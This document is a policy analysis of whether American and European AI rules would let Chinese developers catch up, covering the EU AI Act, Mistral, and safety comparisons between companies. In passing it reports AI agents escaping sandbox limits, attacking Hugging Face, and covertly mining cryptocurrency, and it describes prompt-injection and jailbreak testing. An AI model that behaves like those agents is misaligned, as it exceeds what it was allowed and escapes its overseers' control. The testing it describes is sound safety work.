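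It is hard to tell whether research is already accelerating. Anthropic describes "a period of great acceleration" as AI helps to train new AI, though it uses this claim to argue for policies that would benefit it. On Epoch AI's index, the leaders gained eight points in roughly four months in 2026, a rate of 24 points a year, well above the longer-run rate of 14. But this could easily reflect a few unusually good releases. Since September 2024, the top score has risen fairly steadily, even as AI took over more of the work. One possible reason is that each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the last, which offsets part of the gain from automation.

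The evidence doesn't justify multiplying every delay by two or three today, but it does make a fixed percentage slowdown riskier the longer it lasts, because its effect on the lead could double even if the law stays the same. A legislator who wanted such a rule could set it to expire well before 28 months and make renewal depend on new measurements of the lead and the pace.

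## Apply the same test to European rules

No European developer is at the frontier, so a European rule would affect L, the American lead over China, only if it changed what American or Chinese developers do. It could also leave European developers further behind, but that wouldn't change L.

The strongest European developer is Mistral. If it stopped all research tomorrow, the best American models would still be about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. So people who say that European rules help China usually mean that Chinese companies would win customers in Europe, not that China would close this gap.

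### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the lower tier starts at 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language. Developers in this tier must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

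Models in the upper tier have what the law calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the upper tier and change the threshold as the technology improves. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers plan their compute in advance, so they should know before training ends whether a model will cross it.

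Article 55 requires upper-tier developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each upper-tier model before putting it on the market.

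None of these duties makes a developer stop training or wait for official approval. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, much as China's 2023 measures do. An American company can therefore finish a model and use it internally before releasing it in Europe. On the assumption used for American reporting rules, the company would lose about a week a year to paperwork, and probably less, since much of the same work also meets California's and New York's requirements.

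The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict access and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could owe $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest fine in New York's law. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), but developers don't have to wait for its evaluation before releasing a model.

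So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August, one about safety and security and one to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training summaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Answering the Commission's questions takes staff time, but there is no sign yet that it has delayed a model.

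### Chinese models that anyone can download

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based and even if the model is free, according to White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024). Under the Commission's guidelines, publishing a model for download counts as putting it on the market. On paper, then, Moonshot and Z.ai get no general exemption that OpenAI doesn't also get.

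Many Chinese models may still fall below the upper tier. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. (Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.) So

tokens needed to reach the threshold = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion and would need about 104 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported using for Qwen3 in 2025. These estimates leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning, so they can't show for certain whether a particular model crosses the threshold. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most popular Chinese model on OpenRouter, may well fall outside the testing and security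 duties unless the Commission moves it into the upper tier by a separate decision.

Enforcing the rules against a Chinese developer is harder still. The law makes importers and distributors responsible for some AI systems, but according to the law firm Freshfields, those roles don't exist for general-purpose models. If a Chinese developer ignored a fine and had no assets in Europe, the Commission would have little to seize. It could order the model off the market, but European companies would keep the copies they had already downloaded. An American developer that sells access from its own servers can't ignore such an order unless it is willing to lose its European customers.

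The strongest argument that European rules favour China is that a law that treats all companies alike may constrain American ones more, because they have more to lose in Europe. China's advantage is small while the rules mainly require documents and tests, but it would grow if the EU ever required long waits.

### Where Mistral stands

Mistral launched its largest model, Large 4, in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares it with Chinese models on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used before that month's rebuild.

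| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | $0.13 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | $2.01 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | $2.00 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 38 | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 36 | $0.67 |

These scores give a rough estimate of Mistral's lag. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier. Large 4 came out three months later and scored lower, so it was probably more than eight months behind. But this estimate mixes two indexes, and Kimi K3 had been only a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index. A reasonable working estimate is that Mistral is ten months behind American models and three months behind Chinese ones, though this could be off by several months.

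Mistral does better at hacking. Mistral says Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and fixing software flaws, the highest of any model. Over three such tests, Large 4 scored 50, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Grok 4.7, both at 56. It beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 by a wide margin, but only because they refused some of the tasks. A bank that wants help finding its own security weaknesses may reasonably prefer a less capable model that will do the work.

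In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which it calls the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the lead investors was a fund of about €5 billion that the Commission set up so that such companies would not have to raise money abroad. Yet the whole round would cover only about a year of spending for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold. Mistral expects more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue this year, according to Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*.

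Mistral is even further behind in compute. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* describes a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and a capacity of 44 megawatts. The Institute for Progress estimates this year's American production at the equivalent of about 500 times that many chips, and even its low estimate for Huawei is more than four times that many. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

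### Why Europe is behind

Critics of regulation often cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission on Europe's economic weakness. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, did blame regulation. He counted about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and noted that some leading models already exceeded the AI Act's compute threshold. But he also described a shortage of capital, expensive energy and a market that national rules still divide. EU venture funds raised 5 percent of the world's total, compared with 52 percent for American funds, and European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

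Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued the same year that people who blame digital regulation are mostly wrong about the cause. She pointed to Europe's unfinished single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract enough foreign talent.

The dates support her on the AI Act. Europe was already well behind when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its fines began a year later. But the dates don't rule out an effect from older laws, because the EU's privacy law has applied since 2018. Companies may also have held back because they saw the AI Act coming.

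Artificial Analysis ranks Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. Britain, Japan and Canada have no equivalent of the AI Act, and they have richer capital markets or cheaper power than much of the EU, yet none of them has produced a better model. Google does important research in London, but it is an American company and owns the results. If European regulation were the main obstacle, some other rich democracy would probably have built a better model than France has.

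Capital seems to matter most, because it buys chips. Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, going from 44 to 200 would be worth

3.25 × log₂(200 ÷ 44) ≈ 7.1 months

if its rivals stood still. They won't, but the figure is about 30 times what a week of compliance work costs in a year.

The price of electricity matters less than Draghi's comparison suggests. Mistral's 44-megawatt data centre would use about 385,000 megawatt-hours a year running constantly at full power. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about €39 million, and halving the price would save about €19 million. Mistral borrowed €723 million for the data centre. A shortage of grid connections would do more harm than high prices, since a company can't run its chips without a connection.

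Market size is harder to separate from regulation. If a start-up must satisfy 27 national authorities, it in effect faces 27 smaller markets, and replacing several national rules with one European rule could help it grow. Demand is also weak. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) cites a European Central Bank study in which 70 percent of euro-area firms used AI but only 7 percent used it intensively. Repealing the AI Act's duties for frontier models would do little to raise demand.

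### Models withheld and companies that moved

Most large developers have chosen to work with the European rules. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Soares names no Chinese signatory, though her list is not complete. Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act, so Meta has to show that it complies another way.

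Companies have withheld some products from Europe. In 2024 Meta held back its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though the main dispute was about privacy law. In September 2026 Apple launched a new AI version of Siri without offering it on iPhones in the EU. That dispute was over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open its system to rival assistants. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* mentions the AI Act only as background. The Commission refused Apple's request for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The Commission's spokesperson said the decision to withhold Siri was "Apple's and Apple's only".

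European users lost something in both cases, but neither company stopped developing its product. Meta released its models elsewhere, and Apple's engineers can keep improving Siri with American users. The rules delay access in one region, so d is close to zero.

The American government caused Europe's most serious loss of access to AI models in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the Commission objected that such controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). Even before the ban, Anthropic had refused European regulators access to Mythos. Mistral was reportedly discussing a substitute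 with European banks at the time (Semafor, *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*). Treating every late arrival of a model in Europe as an effect of European law would wrongly include these delays.

Draghi found that nearly 30 percent of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Those moves came before the AI Act. If a European AI company also moved to the United States, Europe would lose tax revenue and some control over the technology, but the American lead over China would be more likely to grow than to shrink. Mistral, by contrast, is building data centres in France and Sweden.

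In 2026 the EU amended its AI law to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring or education, so the delay mainly helps companies that build and use systems for those purposes. It suggests that European governments thought the rules were too costly or not ready. But the EU left the duties for frontier models in place and began enforcing them on time.

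### European developers at half speed for a year

Suppose the EU passed a much harsher law that halved the pace of every developer based there for a year, and that it didn't bind anyone else. Mistral starts ten months behind American models and three behind Chinese ones. It loses

0.5 × 12 = 6 months

and ends the year 16 months behind American models and nine behind Chinese ones. At the world frontier,

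L′ = 7 − 0 + 0 + 0 = 7

The European delay doesn't appear in the formula, because d counts only what American developers lose. American and Chinese developers would have less Mistral research to learn from, but they already have better models, so the effect would be tiny.

Customers would be affected sooner. Many chose Mistral because they can run its models on their own machines, and the closest substitutes with better scores are Chinese. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores eight points higher than Large 4 and costs about a ninth as much per task. Other customers want a European supplier for political reasons and would hesitate to switch to a Chinese one. Some would stay with an ageing Mistral model, and others would buy access from American companies.

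Nobody knows how customers leaving Mistral would divide between American and Chinese developers, but the sums are small. If Mistral lost half of $1 billion in annual revenue and half of that loss went to Chinese developers, they would gain $250 million a year, less than a month's spending for a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold. They would probably get less, because a bank that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own servers doesn't have to pay Z.ai for each use. Chinese developers would probably gain more users than American developers but less revenue.

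The real AI Act binds foreign companies too, so a harsher version could affect the frontier through its effect on American developers. Suppose an American company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, close to Apple's 27 percent. If it left rather than comply, and cut its research in proportion, it would lose three months of progress a year. If every leading American developer did the same,

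L′ = 7 − 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 5.5

with Chinese developers losing half as much, or 4 if they lost nothing. This is close to a worst case, since investors might replace the lost income, and a company facing such a loss would put up with a good deal of paperwork first.

A long wait before release in Europe could move customers to Chinese models without slowing anyone's research. If the EU held back American models for six months while Chinese ones remained free to download, the American lead on the European market would fall from seven months to one. The hold would not also delay Chinese developers, as an American hold would, because they could study the new models as soon as they went on sale in the United States. After an eight-month hold, the Chinese models available in Europe would be better than the American ones, even though American developers were as far ahead as before.

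## Compare how careful American, Chinese and European developers are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish more about their safety work than any Chinese developer or Mistral, and they report more tests for dangerous abilities. But Elon Musk's xAI gets a lower overall safety score than two Chinese companies, and the worst known accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. If a rule helped Chinese developers gain ground, the effect on safety would depend on the type of harm and which American companies lost ground.

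AI can do harm by accident, when a system does something nobody asked for. Customers can misuse it, for example to hack a bank. A government can also use a model as its makers intended, to watch its citizens or choose targets in a war. Precautions against one of these harms may not prevent the others. A model that refuses criminals' requests may still break out of its test environment, and neither refusals nor secure tests restrain a government that has a contract with the developer.

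### Nine companies, one index

The broadest independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Governance |
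|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C− |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
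| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice the gap between those averages. No company scored above a D+ on planning for AI that escapes human control.

The index partly measures openness. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Its indicators include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Of the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. Chinese developers tend to follow official standards, sometimes even in draft, and make fewer public promises of their own. The reviewers had a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this, but a company that tested thoroughly in private could still get an F.

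Mistral, which also ignored the survey, says the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models for download, and some indicators suit closed models better. But testing for dangerous abilities before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

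The index leaves out Moonshot, which makes some of the best Chinese models. Its evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Promises and tests before release

A safety framework sets out which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model develops them. All five American companies in the index have published one. The three Chinese companies have instead signed a set of commitments from a state research institute, and Mistral has signed the international commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024. Signing doesn't prove much, since AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

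American developers also publish more about their tests. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7. Meta couldn't rule out that its Muse Spark model could contribute seriously to chemical or biological attacks, and added safeguards before release. The index lists no published tests of this kind for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai says it ran its final safety tests on the version of GLM-5 that it released, but gives no details. xAI reports tests in biology, chemistry and hacking, but has no procedure that connects a bad result to the decision to release.

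Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the index found much the same pattern. But at least one Chinese developer that isn't a company, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, has published a plan for reducing risks and the results of its own tests on frontier models.

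Chinese officials have begun to discuss the same dangers. The 2025 version of China's AI safety governance framework covers catastrophic risks and open models more fully than the first did, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among dangerous abilities, but it requires developers to test only for hacking. Neither document is binding. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found at China's main AI conference that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the law. They therefore have little reason to run tests that the law doesn't require.

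Several people at the conference said American chip limits leave Chinese developers too little compute for testing. That may be partly true of small companies. Two leading American testing organisations together spend $20 million a year, about a fifth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. But CAISI reports that investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, and Alibaba is much richer, so both could afford to run more tests than they publish.

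American developers' lead in safety promises has shrunk. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in 2026 and now says only that it will consider a pause, depending partly on competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

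Outside scrutiny is limited everywhere. The index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to internal use, and it said some staff were already using the model widely before the testing finished. A model dangerous to its own developer could do harm during that period.

### Refusing to help an attacker

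UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or carry out offensive hacking. The study doesn't show whether American models are better protected. It compared hacking ability, and the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 was a proper comparison because it left the American models' safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that came without a malicious explanation. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

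CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its email, calendar or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against American models, but later than against other open-weight models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as anyone who downloads the model could. Z.ai's own service may refuse more requests, but because the model's weights are open, a determined attacker can avoid that service by downloading the model, and can also remove its refusals altogether.

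These results are much better than older ones that critics still cite. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic used those figures in May 2026 as evidence about Chinese developers generally, but they describe a model from 2025, and GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can do better. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reports a similar split in the organisation's tests from early 2026. Safeguards against misuse were improving, while protection against loss of control had stagnated.

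An American company is responsible for one of the largest known cases of misuse. Researchers estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, created about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI at first blamed its users and later announced restrictions, but journalists found that the separate Grok app still made such images. Z.ai and Alibaba both score better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes incidents like this.

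### Models that anyone can download

The most common safety objection to Chinese developers is probably that they publish their model weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company that sells access to its model can quickly close an abuser's account or add a filter, but Moonshot can't do either once someone is running a copy on their own computer.

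Open-weight models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used them to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. And no government can cut off users who already have a copy, whereas in June the American government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks.

The balance probably gets worse as models improve. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. An open model that succeeded as often as those two would help many more attackers.

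This gives the American lead some value for safety even if Chinese developers are just as careful. Anthropic says that the maker of Firefox, a partner that got Mythos Preview early, fixed more security flaws in April than in all of 2025. The longer an open model takes to reach the same level, the more time defenders have for such repairs. A rule that shortens the lead by a month gives them a month less, unless American developers hold their own models back and give defenders access first.

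Stronger American safeguards may also make Chinese models less dangerous. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking. The Decoder suggests this as a reason Kimi K3 does much worse at hacking than at general tests, though Moonshot may simply have worked harder on other skills.

The objection may apply less to China in future because, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers have started to keep their best models to themselves. Mistral's open models are weaker but raise the same concerns.

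### Security against theft

If someone steals a careful developer's model, it can end up with people who are less careful. Companies reveal so little about how they protect their model weights that the Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade those protections. Google DeepMind gets some credit for matching its protections to RAND's security levels, but outsiders can't check how well the protections work.

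The known security lapses are at companies with low grades. In 2025 researchers found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, containing more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour of being told, but never replied to the researchers. In May 2026 hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. Two lapses are too few to establish a ranking, and they don't show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Anthropic's best model.

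### Why China has fewer known accidents

According to the public record, American developers had the worse accidents in 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent's escape from its internet limits, and the less severe incidents that Amodei acknowledged at Anthropic and across the industry.

The best-documented Chinese case occurred during routine training at Alibaba. Without being told to, an agent explored the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught this before the researchers noticed. The researchers described the episode in a paper, and the index's reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly.

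Chinese developers may control their agents better, but the evidence is weak. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies have signed commitments on agent safety and that a standards body has drafted guidance on installing and running agents securely. A signed commitment shows little about what happens during training, and Chinese developers publish fewer tests that could confirm it.

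Weaker models are a more convincing explanation. An agent that usually fails halfway through a network attack will rarely reach another company's systems. Chinese developers also have less compute, so they probably run fewer agents. But Alibaba's agent had only 30 billion parameters, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to misbehave.

Less disclosure in China probably matters as well. The index takes most of its incidents from company statements and the English-language press, which are more likely to report an accident in California than one in Hangzhou. Alibaba's researchers chose to publish their case, but China's 2023 measures wouldn't have required them to.

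No one can yet tell how much each explanation contributes. If the main one is that Chinese models are weaker, similar incidents should start in China in early 2027, about seven months after the American ones. If none come to light, either Chinese developers are more careful with agents than their published work suggests, or they aren't disclosing their incidents. For now, the short list of Chinese accidents is poor evidence of safety, and the longer American list partly reflects better models and more openness.

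### When the user is a government

Some people would oppose a Chinese lead even if Chinese developers tested their models perfectly. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on their power. It points to Xinjiang, where the authorities already use facial recognition and other surveillance against ethnic minorities. It adds that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

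Anthropic would profit from policies that hold back its Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The argument is strongest for abilities where being first matters, such as finding software flaws before anyone has fixed them. It is weaker for repression inside China, because facial recognition doesn't need a frontier model and a government that controls its own networks can use a model that is seven months old. Anthropic itself says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

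American companies also sell AI to the American military. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Press reports suggest that Claude may have played a part in targeting before a strike on an Iranian school in February that killed at least 175 people, most of them girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating when the index appeared in July. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude.

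The biggest difference is how far anyone can object. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, then added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance after public criticism. Anthropic's refusal led to a public argument, a court case and a changed contract, though the government still had access to AI. The index records nothing comparable in China. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of helping the Chinese military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny it, and DeepSeek hasn't answered.

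Mistral lets its customers decide how to use its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said those choices "are not our business". Defence work brings in 10 to 15 percent of the company's revenue.

The argument about state power is a good reason to keep a lead, but it doesn't show that every rule endangers that lead. Someone who fully accepts the argument can still support a reporting duty that delays developers by a week a year.

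### Who would gain under each kind of rule

An American rule might benefit Chinese developers. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three Chinese companies in the index have not published safety frameworks of their own, and they publish fewer tests for dangerous abilities. In CAISI's comparison, their models answered sensitive biology questions more often. They also face fewer public checks on how their government uses AI. They do slightly worse than xAI on risk assessment but better on current harms. Chinese developers are therefore less careful than the leading American companies on most measures that outsiders can check, but not less careful than every American company. Nobody knows how they compare on accidents.

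Chinese developers will train their models whether or not Congress acts, and a small American delay wouldn't by itself make them less careful. But it could change who reaches a dangerous ability first. If Chinese developers got there first and published the model, defenders would have no earlier American model to prepare with.

Under a European rule, most of the immediate gain would go to American companies, and some to Chinese ones. A customer who left Mistral for Anthropic or Google would move to a developer with much better published testing. One who switched to GLM-5.3 would get a model whose developer scores half a point higher than Mistral, which means little when both are near the bottom. On these measures, Europe's customers would not end up using less safe models, though Europe would have reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

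The AI Act could also improve Mistral. It requires developers to test and secure the most powerful models, and these requirements cover much of what the reviewers found missing at Mistral.

### The gain from binding the least careful

When one company adopts a precaution voluntarily, the least careful company can ignore it. A uniform domestic rule binds both, so the least careful company has to change the most. The index's reviewers want a "floor of practice" for this reason. They also warn that if companies relax their precautions whenever a competitor does, standards will fall at all of them. A rule removes that reason to relax, at least among companies in the same country.

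Some evidence suggests that laws have this effect. All five American companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But better documents may not make models safer. xAI's framework still doesn't say who would stop a release, and an auditor who only checks whether a company has followed its own plan can't do much if the plan requires little.

A legislator can compare this gain with the cost of a smaller lead:

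A > (q × X) + (m × r)

Suppose a rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe at an American developer by A over the life of the rule. It also raises the chance that Chinese developers take the lead by q, and the risk is higher by X if they do. The rule shortens the American lead by m months, and each month lost adds r to the risk because defenders have less time. The rule makes a catastrophe less likely overall if A is greater than qX + mr.

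Suppose four American developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the least careful has a 4 percent chance. These numbers are invented. A rule that halved the risk at the least careful developer would make A about 2 percentage points, four times the gain from halving it at one of the others. If a Chinese lead would add 20 points of risk, and the rule costs one month of lead worth half a point, then

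q < (2 − 0.5) ÷ 20 = 7.5 percent

The rule is worth having if it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than 7.5 percentage points. A reporting rule that delays developers by a week a year should easily meet that test, provided it changes what the least careful company does. Cutting American compute to a quarter probably would not meet it if the lead were only four months, unless the cut also made American developers much safer.

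People who disagree about a rule often disagree about X. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would bring lasting military domination might put X at 60 points, which would lower the limit on q to 2.5. Someone who thinks Chinese developers would be about as safe as xAI, and who doesn't fear the Chinese government more than their own, would put X near zero and accept a much larger delay.
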